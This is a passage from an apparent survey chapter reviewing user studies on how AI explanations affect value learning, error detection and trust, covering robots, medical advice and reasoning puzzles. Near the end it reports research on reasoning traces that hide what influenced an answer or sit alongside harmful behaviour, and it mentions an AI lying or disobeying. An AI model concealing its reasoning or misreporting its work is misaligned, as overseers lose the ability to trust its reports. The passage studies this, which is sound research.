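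An answer also has a pragmatic meaning, which comes from what the commander could have answered instead. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who says they like "warm" coffee. "Warm" is close in meaning to "hot", but a person who liked hot coffee would have said "hot".

With three routes to accept or reject, the commander has 2³ = 8 possible answers. The scouts calculate how each answer would change their estimate of the commander's values, and assume that the commander tends to pick the one that moves the estimate closest to their true values. The scouts then take an extra step in the direction that distinguishes the actual answer from the alternatives. This method includes the same incentive to teach as the cooperative game in the previous section, but is easier for the person, who only has to anticipate the literal update.

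### What the scouts learned

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to play with no, brief or full explanations. A brief explanation gives the main benefit of a route, for example that it ranks in the top 1 per cent for saving time. A full explanation adds the drawbacks and describes how the scouts' estimate of the commander's values is changing. The analysis covers 135 people, 45 in each group.

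| Group | Kendall's coefficient at the end | Goal pairs in the right order | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | about 0.2 | about 60% | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | about 0.4 | about 70% | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | about 0.5 | about 75% | 32.3 minutes |

Kendall's coefficient, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. Four goals form six pairs. For each pair, the two rankings either agree or disagree about which goal matters more, and

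τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

If the true order is time, exploration, devices, resources, and the scouts swap exploration and devices, then five pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 4/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and guessing gives 0 on average. The percentages in the table are the share of pairs in the right order, (1 + τ)/2. They are approximate because some of the assigned values were tied.

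All three groups of scouts learned during the game, but those that explained themselves learned significantly more. The difference appeared a quarter of the way through and lasted, though it was not huge. Guessing gets three of six pairs right, scouts without explanations got about 3.6, and those with full explanations got about 4.5.

The scouts used the same learning algorithm in every group, so the explanations must have worked by changing people's answers. The game made this fairly easy because the assigned percentages stayed on the screen. A participant who read that a route was good for saving time could compare that with the percentage assigned to time, without working out from the map what the route would achieve. People whose values are only in their heads may find explanations less useful, or may need them more.

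After attention checks left 148 participants, Yuan and colleagues removed 13 whose alignment scores were unusually high or low. Removing people because of their results makes each group look more uniform than it was, but the differences between groups were strong enough (p < 0.001) that the removals probably don't account for them.

### What people learned about the scouts

Every two proposals, participants used sliders to estimate the scouts' current values. Those who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end of the game than at the start. Both groups that received explanations improved. Participants given full explanations were the most accurate in the second half of the game, and their estimates levelled off about halfway through, compared with three-quarters of the way through for those given brief explanations.

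Full explanations had an advantage on this measure because they described the scouts' changing values, which is close to telling people the answer. They also took about ten minutes longer than brief ones, and the scouts' own estimates were not significantly better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that a choice among eight answers was too coarse to show a better understanding. A sentence about the main benefit may be enough if the aim is only to teach the AI, but the extra detail is more useful if people also need to predict what the AI will do next.

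### Why trust did not change

Participants also reported their confidence in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts were to cause harm. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that trust depends on many things besides explanation, including how socially intelligent a robot seems, and that a short game may not change such impressions. The scouts also always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them in any version.

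The second reason seems more convincing, because so little was at stake. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that better alignment automatically produces trust. The scouts that gave no explanations had learned the least, but people did not report measurably lower trust in them. With 45 people per group, a small difference could have gone undetected.

### What the game leaves out

Yuan and colleagues assigned each participant one of seven value profiles. Four profiles had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and in one, everything mattered except resources. The researchers could therefore score the algorithm's estimates against known values, but real teammates may be unsure of their values or change them during a mission. The learning algorithm also assumes a cooperative user. It would treat a careless rejection as evidence of the user's values, and the pragmatic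 step would push the estimate further in the wrong direction.

Yuan and colleagues also did not test whether aligned teams did better at the task, leaving that to future work. Li and Song (2025) measured performance in *Co-Alignment*, using a navigation task in which one partner sees a whole 8-by-8 map and sends short messages to an AI that sees only the nearest tiles. The team reached its goal in 85.5 per cent of runs when both partners adapted, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI did. But the "human" partner was a program. The adaptive version also had several components that the baseline lacked, including an instructor that sends guidance, so mutual adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

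### Knowing what the person was paying attention to

In the worked update, the explanation helps only if the AI knows to treat the next answer as more reliable. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this effect in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, using a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table. People teach the arm by guiding it with their hands. Someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

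Their model of a demonstration shows why:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

For each feature, such as distance to the laptop, φ measures the path on that feature, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product βθ affects the probability, so a person who doesn't care about a feature looks the same as one who isn't attending to it.

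The robot therefore checks which features vary widely between demonstrations and states its uncertainty, for example about how to handle the distance to the laptop. It then asks for more demonstrations and assigns them a high β on the feature it named.

Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. In one condition the robot named the feature, in another it showed the path it would currently take, and in a third it only asked for more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's preferred paths, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best paths. The paths improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it showed its current path.

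Most of the advantage came from the high-β weighting. Without it, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the robot slightly worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But the weighting is justified only if the robot has told the person what to attend to. People who heard an explanation overwhelmingly reported emphasizing the feature it named, while those who watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem.

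In this study the robot always named the right feature. If it had named the wrong one, its extra confidence would have been misplaced. The explanations did not reduce workload, and participants didn't clearly prefer them. Five liked explanations best, five liked seeing the path, and two liked having no guidance. One participant who liked seeing the path found it easier to make a small change to something concrete.

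Merker's robot reports what it is uncertain about, while Yuan's scouts avoid uncertain proposals so that they look reliable. Neither experiment tested whether reporting uncertainty lowers trust.

An explanation can also change what an AI should infer when a person gives no input. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), people control a robot together with software that tries to guess their goal and help. If a display shows that the guess is correct, the person has less reason to keep steering, so a lack of input becomes evidence that the guess was right. A learning algorithm designed for people who can't see the guess would not use this evidence. In the user study, people who could see the guess needed fewer inputs when the algorithm took this into account than when it learned in the usual way.

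### Explaining the learned reward

To correct the AI's values directly instead of one plan at a time, a person needs to understand the reward function it has learned. In the search task from the first section, the AI could report a health weight of 0.8 and a time weight of 0.2. It could also show what it would recommend at several sites, describe its general approach in words, or split its forecast for one site into expected injury and expected delay.

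*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested two such displays on 124 people without technical training. One was a saliency map, which highlights what the agent is attending to. The other was a set of bars that split the agent's expected reward into types. Participants formed a significantly better mental model of the agent only when they had both displays.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broader range of techniques in scenarios of varying complexity. In the experiments for Sanneman's thesis, complexity depended on the number of features in the reward function, tasks a person had to do at once, and agents in the team. People rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, which suggests that many agents with simple plans may be easier to understand than a few with complicated ones.

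Given the workload that complete explanations cause, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to decide how much to leave out. They group features that have similar rewards and explain the groups. To choose the groups, they maximize

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

X stands for the features, Y for the reward and Z for the groups. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits the groups carry about the reward. I(X;Z) is the number of bits they carry about the features, and it measures complexity. This β is unrelated to the earlier ones and sets how heavily complexity counts against an explanation.

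Suppose a map has four equally common types of ground, with rewards of 10, 9, −8 and −9. Naming one type takes two bits. If the explanation mentions only "good ground" (average 9.5) and "bad ground" (average −8.5), one bit is enough, and a person who uses the averages is off by just 0.5 each time. Sanneman and colleagues call this error distortion.

Sanneman and colleagues tested such explanations on people in two settings, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, people reported a higher workload when the explanations were more complex, and had a poorer grasp of which features mattered when the explanations were more distorted. Distortion predicted how well people understood the agent's behaviour in the grid setting but not in the sample setting. The sample setting required more complicated pictures, and they conclude that a good grouping still needs a clear display.

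Explanations don't always increase workload. In some of the cited studies, they reduced it by giving people information they needed, while other studies found little effect. Merker's study, in which participants had to move the same arm through the same motion whatever the robot told them, fits the second group.

### Catching a wrong reward before it causes harm

A critic can also detect a wrong reward function from the AI's explanation of a familiar scene, as with the self-driving car in the previous section.

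*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), an earlier paper by Mahmud and colleagues, gives another example. An agent is supposed to learn to avoid water on a grid, but in its training examples the water is always in the same squares, so it may learn to avoid those squares instead. A large weight on location reveals the mistake before the agent reaches a new map.

The AI fits a reward function to ranked pairs of paths, then explains the reward at a set of test states. It discards reward functions that conflict with the critic's choices between explanations, and repeats the tests until it passes them all.

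The researchers tried this in five simulated tasks, each with a misleading pattern in the training data. The table gives the average reward on new versions of each task, where higher is better.

| Task | No explanations | Gradient explanations | Saliency maps | True reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for dogs and pedestrians | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
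| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Planning a safe drive | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Agents that learned from rankings of the gradient explanations described in the previous section did almost as well as agents with the true reward function in four of the five tasks. Adding ranked pairs of paths stopped improving accuracy after 128 pairs in the simpler tasks and 1,024 in the harder ones, because the extra pairs repeated the same misleading pattern.

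Saliency maps show why the form of an explanation matters. They show the size of each weight but not its sign, so a strong reward for stopping near a dog looks the same as a strong penalty for it. With five weights, up to 32 reward functions can produce the same map. In the dog task, feedback on saliency maps made the car do much worse than it did with no explanations. The critic approved explanations that identified the right feature but not whether it was good or bad.

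The feedback in these tests was simulated, and the method needed a lot of it. In theory seven comparisons are nearly enough, but in practice accuracy peaked at 64 for linear reward functions and 256 for the others. The theory assumes that explanations point in random directions, but the explanations of similar reward functions may not. Few people would be willing to make 256 comparisons of numerical weights. Mahmud and colleagues planned to use explanations in ordinary language and to work out what the method can guarantee when the critic makes mistakes.

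### Correcting preferences in words

Language models make such a conversation much easier. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a system that states what it has inferred from a person's choices and lets the person correct it. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* may want emotional depth, an older film or anything but a spoof. An ordinary preference model treats all such differences as possible reasons.

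In advance, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films and privacy or tradition for moral dilemmas. The system then finds the direction in its numerical representation that corresponds to each name. After every choice, it shows the three most relevant inferences, for instance that the person loves highly emotional films. Some participants could keep or remove each inference, while others could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The final model fits the person's choices but leans towards the statements they confirmed.

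Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, with 20 choices each. Limiting the model to the named dimensions, with no corrections, made its predictions of people's other choices 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 for films than using the same number of random dimensions. Corrections had smaller and less regular effects:

| Type of correction | Further gain, moral dilemmas | Further gain, films |
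|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Move along a scale | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

The corrections helped most after the first few choices, when the model had little other data. With more choices, the model without corrections did just as well. This fits the worked update, in which an explanation makes each answer more informative, but enough unexplained answers lead to the same conclusion.

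In the film study, people who could keep or remove inferences about their tastes clearly preferred the resulting summary and rated its predictions as better, although their corrections hadn't improved its accuracy. A person's approval of an AI's account of their values is therefore weak evidence that the account is right, since being able to edit it may be enough to make it feel right.

Unlike the commanders in the scout game, these participants had their own preferences. Research on robots still tends to assign preferences to participants. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), twelve people typed corrections to a robot arm until it followed a preference the researchers chose, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The robot had learned the preference by the end of the sequence, even from imprecise wording. The study is a useful test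 of whether a robot can understand a correction, but it doesn't test whether people can recognize and express what they want.

An assistant can also infer preferences from edits without asking. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that helps organize events and compares its draft plans and emails with the user's edited versions. It writes a short note about each change, for example that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks". In another example, the user drops two people from an outreach plan and keeps two others, and the agent notes that the two who stayed are faculty members. The user may prefer faculty, or the other two may have been on holiday. The user can easily clarify this, but only if the agent shows them its inference.

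Even a correct inference may not change what the agent does. *TellOnce* (2026) deals with standing instructions to coding agents, such as to clean up temporary files before finishing. When the agent was given the user's rules as plain text, it complied 55.0 per cent of the time. Compliance rose to 70.1 per cent when the system stored each rule with a description of where it applied and a specific check to run during the work. An agent can therefore state a user's preference accurately and still fail to follow it in almost a third of cases, so the user has to check the work as well as the statement.

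## Choosing explanations that help people catch the AI's errors

In the scout game, explanations helped an AI learn about a person. Helping the person catch the AI's mistakes is a different task. A good explanation makes people more likely to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, while a merely convincing one makes them more likely to accept both. To tell the two apart, researchers compare people who see explanations with people who don't, and score their decisions separately for correct and wrong advice.

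### Advice to medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students 15 prescribing problems each. Each problem described a patient and listed five drugs, one of them correct. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half the students also saw the AI's reasoning, such as why a patient's cholesterol results favoured one drug. The AI was right about 73 per cent of the time, and the students averaged 61.7 per cent on similar questions without help.

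Accuracy in the table is the probability that students finally put on the correct drug.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Khanna and colleagues account for this with a small change to Bayes' rule. Suppose a student gives the recommended drug a probability of p before seeing the advice, and the AI has accuracy μ. If the AI's errors are equally likely to fall on any of the other four drugs, the student's new probability for the recommended drug should be

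pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

In their model, an explanation multiplies pμ by e^(λq) in both the numerator and the denominator. The variable q is how good the explanation seems, and λ is how strongly that impression sways the student.

A student gives drug A a 40 per cent chance of being correct and drug B 30 per cent, then sees the AI recommend B. With μ = 0.73, the student should raise B to 82 per cent and cut A to 10 per cent. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight the student gives the advice, B rises to 90 per cent and A drops to 6 per cent. This helps the student if B is correct and hurts if A is, and the explanation is equally persuasive either way.

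Students could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones slightly, although the model assumes that the AI explains both equally convincingly. Khanna and colleagues inferred from how far students moved that they treated explained advice as 88.2 per cent accurate when it was right and 79.2 per cent accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9 and 75.8 per cent. Explanations therefore increased the weight students gave to both right and wrong advice, which was already too high.

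### The break-even accuracy

Whether explanations pay off overall depends on how often the AI is right. At 73 per cent accuracy, the net effect is

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

The gain and the loss cancel out when the AI's accuracy is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44 per cent. On these figures, explanations improve decisions on average when the AI is right more often than that.

This calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same as the AI gets better or worse, but they may not, since people who often catch an AI in mistakes would probably give its explanations less weight. The estimates are also unsettled, because another draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, describes the same number of students and decisions but reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. Those figures put the break-even point at 52 per cent and the net effect at 1.9 points.

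The average also hides large differences. The break-even points in this table come from the same formula.

| Group | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
| Advice named one drug | +6.6 | −3.1 (not significant) | 32% |
| Advice gave probabilities for two drugs | +6.0 | −6.6 | 52% |
| Student's first answer was right | +0.6 (not significant) | −14.4 | 96% |
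| Student's first answer was wrong | +13.9 | −1.3 | 9% |

A student who already has the right answer gains almost nothing from an explanation and can lose a lot. The AI would have to be right on 96 per cent of such problems for explanations to help this student more than they hurt. A designer can't know in advance which students will be right, but can test their general skill. Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations mainly to weaker students, or only when the AI is very confident. They estimated the value of these policies from their data but did not try them out.

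They had expected probabilities, such as "70 per cent B, 30 per cent A", to make students more careful, but concluded that probabilities made the harm from explanations worse. Even so, students who saw probabilities were more accurate when the AI was wrong. Without an explanation, they put 18.2 per cent on the correct drug, compared with 10.4 per cent for those who saw a single recommendation. With an explanation, these figures fell to 11.6 and 7.3 per cent, reducing the advantage of probabilities from 7.8 points to 4.3.

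### Puzzles in pictures and in words

An AI's answer is useful even without an explanation, so an experiment has to separate the effects of the two. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. The explanations made people more confident without making their answers more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent after people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then rose to 3.81.

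Two larger studies compared separate groups of 20 people. One used the visual puzzles, and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's written explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
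| Answer and a heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

In the visual study, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's errors, and those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Cohen and colleagues concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors. In a revised version, they say the groups' differences in error recovery were not statistically significant. They also report no significant gain from explanations, heat maps or probabilities over the AI's answer alone. Each percentage is based on only 80 chances to correct an error, so the data are consistent with either a real effect or none.

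On the LSAT questions, by contrast, people who read the AI's explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers. Readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of the question, but they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful in this study because the AI often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues point out that the two studies used different models and kinds of explanation, so they can't say which difference mattered. They also report the same test statistic for error recovery on the LSAT questions as for accuracy, which is unlikely to be correct for both.

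A team can also use the AI's probabilities to decide whose answer to take. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the team in the visual study would have been if it had taken the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with the 60.5 per cent that the same people achieved by weighing the probabilities themselves. The higher figure is a benchmark calculated from existing answers, and the rule has yet to be tested with a new group of people.

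### More text, more trust

A larger experiment gives little reason to expect better writing to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

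Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = .44), but reliance did (p = .03). People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why it did not improve accuracy. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people noticed the attempt to persuade them and this slowed them down.

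Many AI systems now also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten LSAT-style problems with help from an AI. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, the answer with a summary of the trace beside it, or the full trace followed by the answer. Summaries raised trust and made the system more pleasant to use, but did not change performance. With an open-weight model that produced long traces, people who saw the full trace did worse than those who saw only the answer. Every group greatly overestimated how well it had done.

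This result is hard to reconcile with the 24-point gain that Cohen and colleagues found on the same type of question. Trace summaries aren't written to teach the reader, which may explain part of the difference. But the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues was seven times as large, so the LSAT gain is weak evidence that written explanations generally work for verbal problems.

Using another AI to check the work doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations raised the judges' stated confidence but did not make them more accurate on any of five tasks. Filler text had a similar effect on confidence. Explanations also seemed to make the judges worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data.

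### Arguments for and against

When an explanation argues only for the AI's answer, the reader has to think of the objections. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether the AI could supply those objections. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were right.

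| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full trace judged answers correctly 60.4 per cent of the time, the same as people who read the two-sided explanation. They accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same number of wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

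The two-sided explanation is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because people who saw it accepted wrong answers least often. But its advantage over no explanation is about seven answers in a hundred, and the main results have no significance tests. A searcher who is told both why a site might hold a threat and why the scan might be wrong would at least know what to look for.

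### Giving people something to check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) looks for features of an AI's response that help people catch its errors. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources to confirm details and took contradictions as a warning. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, varying whether the AI's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation and clickable sources.

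Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when they had a consistent explanation or none. Some explanations therefore do hint at an error, and people can use the hint, contrary to the assumption in the medical students' model that explanations give no such hints.

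The result suggests that an interface should point out contradictions. A designer who edits explanations for fluency may remove one of the few signs that an answer is wrong. Language models sometimes invent sources or cite pages that don't support the claim, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links. Explanations and sources also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question.

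Another approach lets people check and correct the AI's intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that a person can name, then uses them to predict the answer. For example, it might predict whether a skin lesion has scales before predicting whether it is cancerous. If the model misses the scales, a doctor can move a slider to mark them as present, and the model updates its answer.

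In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept explanations and corrections with 12 dermatology doctors and trainees, and with 104 lay people who played blackjack. For blackjack, the concepts were facts such as the total of the player's cards. Players with an accurate model chose the best move 84.6 per cent of the time without concept explanations and 91.0 per cent with them. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 per cent. Across both models, the improvement was significant on a one-tailed test (p = .042), but would not have reached the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. Players who made corrections did not do significantly better than those who had no means of making them (p = .27) or those who could have but didn't (p = .195).

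Corrections failed mainly because the models did not weigh the concepts as people did. The doctors and trainees made 93 adjustments, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Someone can therefore fix a real mistake in the explanation and still get the same wrong answer. In the blackjack study, people who made corrections agreed with the model more often, 86.7 per cent of the time compared with 77.1 per cent. The chance to correct an AI may therefore increase trust in it without making the team much better. Similarly, people in the film study in the previous section preferred summaries of their tastes that they had edited, even though their edits had not improved the summaries.

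### Expertise and timing

One person may be able to check an explanation that another has to rely on as their only evidence. Orson Xu and colleagues studied this in an experiment on skin disease with nearly 800 participants, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, and primary care doctors named possible diagnoses for a skin condition. The AI gave its prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a written explanation, as Zewe describes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

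Written explanations had the largest effects on lay people. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, they raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, lay people benefit only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. The AI was right more often than that, so lay people did better overall, but mostly by deferring to a good model. Lay people also found vague, generic explanations more convincing.

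The doctors' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI was wrong. They did best with the prediction alone, and written explanations helped them less than any other kind. The groups are hard to compare directly because the doctors had a different and harder task. Still, medical students who did the doctors' task deferred more to wrong advice than the doctors did, which suggests that clinical experience reduces this deference.

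Both groups deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and for doctors the effect was especially strong when a written explanation came first. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that people commit to a diagnosis before the AI offers alternatives. Fernandes and colleagues likewise recommend drawing out people's own reasoning first.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself. The medical students in Khanna's experiment always did this, and explanations still lowered their scores by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. A first answer also protects people only if they are confident in it, and confident people keep wrong answers as well as right ones. In the three-step puzzle study, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8 per cent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9 per cent of the time when it was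 highest.

Even a medically accurate explanation can mislead people. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of AI support. Written explanations led to overreliance. When the AI's conclusion was wrong, a correct explanation led people to agree with it, and when the conclusion was right, an explanation full of errors put them off. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. A reader can confirm that a shadow is where the AI reported it without confirming the diagnosis drawn from it.

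### After disobedience or a lie

Sometimes the person already knows that the AI has done something wrong and wants to know why. In an experiment with 156 participants, explanations helped trust when the AI had disobeyed but hurt it when the AI had lied.

The distinction between performance trust and moral trust suggests a reason. If a robot ignores its commander's route because debris is in the way, the disobedience looks competent once the commander knows why. A lie damages the belief that the AI is sincere, which also makes its explanation harder to believe. The explanation may also confirm that the false statement was deliberate.

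More trust isn't always a better result. If the robot had no good reason to leave the route, an explanation that restores the commander's trust hides a fault. Testing whether explanations after disobedience are useful therefore also requires measuring whether people can tell good excuses from bad ones.

### Whether the explanation is true of the system

Most of the written explanations in these experiments are justifications, as the first section defines the term. Kim and colleagues state that theirs describe why an answer is correct, and not necessarily why the model gave it. Such explanations can therefore hide that a model reached a correct answer for a bad reason.

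People are poor judges of the difference. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants called the full trace, which came from the model that had produced the answer, helpful in 56.5 per cent of cases. The one-sided explanation had a weaker connection to what had happened, because a different model wrote it afterwards, yet participants called it helpful in 83.0 per cent of cases.

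Reasoning traces can be unfaithful, though a trace seems a better candidate for a faithful explanation because the model produces it on the way to the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found traces that didn't mention something that had biased the model's answer. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found models correcting their own errors without acknowledging it, and Baker and colleagues (2025) found harmless-looking traces alongside harmful behaviour.

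In the 2026 study, researchers went further and inserted short pieces of artificial reasoning containing a hint into a model's trace, which the model processed as if it had generated them itself. They then checked whether the answer changed and asked the model directly about the hint's influence. Across 45,000 samples from three advanced reasoning models, the hints reliably changed answers, and the models systematically failed to disclose this.

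The first result supports reading traces, because if inserted text changes the answer, the trace is part of how the model reaches it. The second is a reason to distrust the explanation a model gives of its reasoning when asked afterwards. Planted hints are unusual, and a model might report its own reasoning more reliably than reasoning someone has inserted, but the earlier findings on omitted biases did not depend on tampering with the trace.

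A reason that appears in a trace may therefore have influenced the answer, but the absence of a reason is weak evidence that it had no influence. If a coding agent's trace doesn't mention skipping a test, a developer can't conclude that the agent ran it. The developer may also not be seeing the full trace, because, as Palod and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead.

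Concept bottleneck models avoid part of this problem because they calculate their answer from the concepts they display. However, Furby's results show that a person who can see the concepts but not their weights still can't predict the answer.

### Choosing by what the recipient can check

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that Fok and Weld, in a survey of earlier work, found that explanations mostly fail to make a person and an AI perform better together than either alone, unless they help the person verify the answer. This suggests that designers should have the AI give an explanation if the recipient can check it against something other than the AI's word, and quickly enough that they will. Otherwise, the AI should give the answer with a probability, add the arguments against it, or pass the decision to someone who can check.

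In the search task, suppose the AI warns of a threat because the drone has filmed a wire across a doorway. The AI should show the searcher the picture, which the searcher can check, ideally after making a first assessment. If the warning comes from a pattern of vibrations that only the software can interpret, a paragraph about vibrations will mainly make the warning more persuasive. An estimated 70 per cent chance of a threat is more useful, provided that about 70 per cent of sites given that estimate have held one. The LSAT study shows why the estimates need to be accurate in this way. When an AI is nearly certain of its wrong answers, people cannot use its probabilities to spot the errors.

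Several of the experiments count against the rule. The doctors in Xu's study were well equipped to check the AI's explanations, but they did best without them. Their ability to check seems to have protected them from harm without helping them much. In Khanna's study, the students who had first chosen the right drug should have been able to spot bad reasoning, but they lost the most when they read it. People who know enough to check an explanation evidently don't always check it.

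Explanations don't always hurt people who can't check them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they had no idea how to solve a problem judged 46.7 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation and between 51.2 and 58.9 per cent with one, depending on the kind of explanation. Khanna's students who started with the wrong drug gained 13.9 points from explanations when the AI was right. A designer who withholds explanations from novices gives up that gain to avoid a smaller loss, which makes sense only if the AI is often wrong or its errors are especially harmful. For a novice with a reliable AI and no expert to turn to, the break-even calculation is a better guide than the rule.

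The rule also applies only to errors in a particular answer. The drone's picture of the wire can confirm a reason for waiting, but it doesn't show how the AI weighs health against time, and neither did the scan reading in the first section.

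## Setting trust at the level the AI deserves

A searcher rarely sees the AI's reward weights, but does see how each recommendation turns out. Good and bad outcomes change the searcher's trust, which affects whether the searcher accepts the next recommendation. Bhat and colleagues modeled this cycle mathematically, which makes it possible to calculate how much a difference in weights would reduce trust.

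### The Beta trust model

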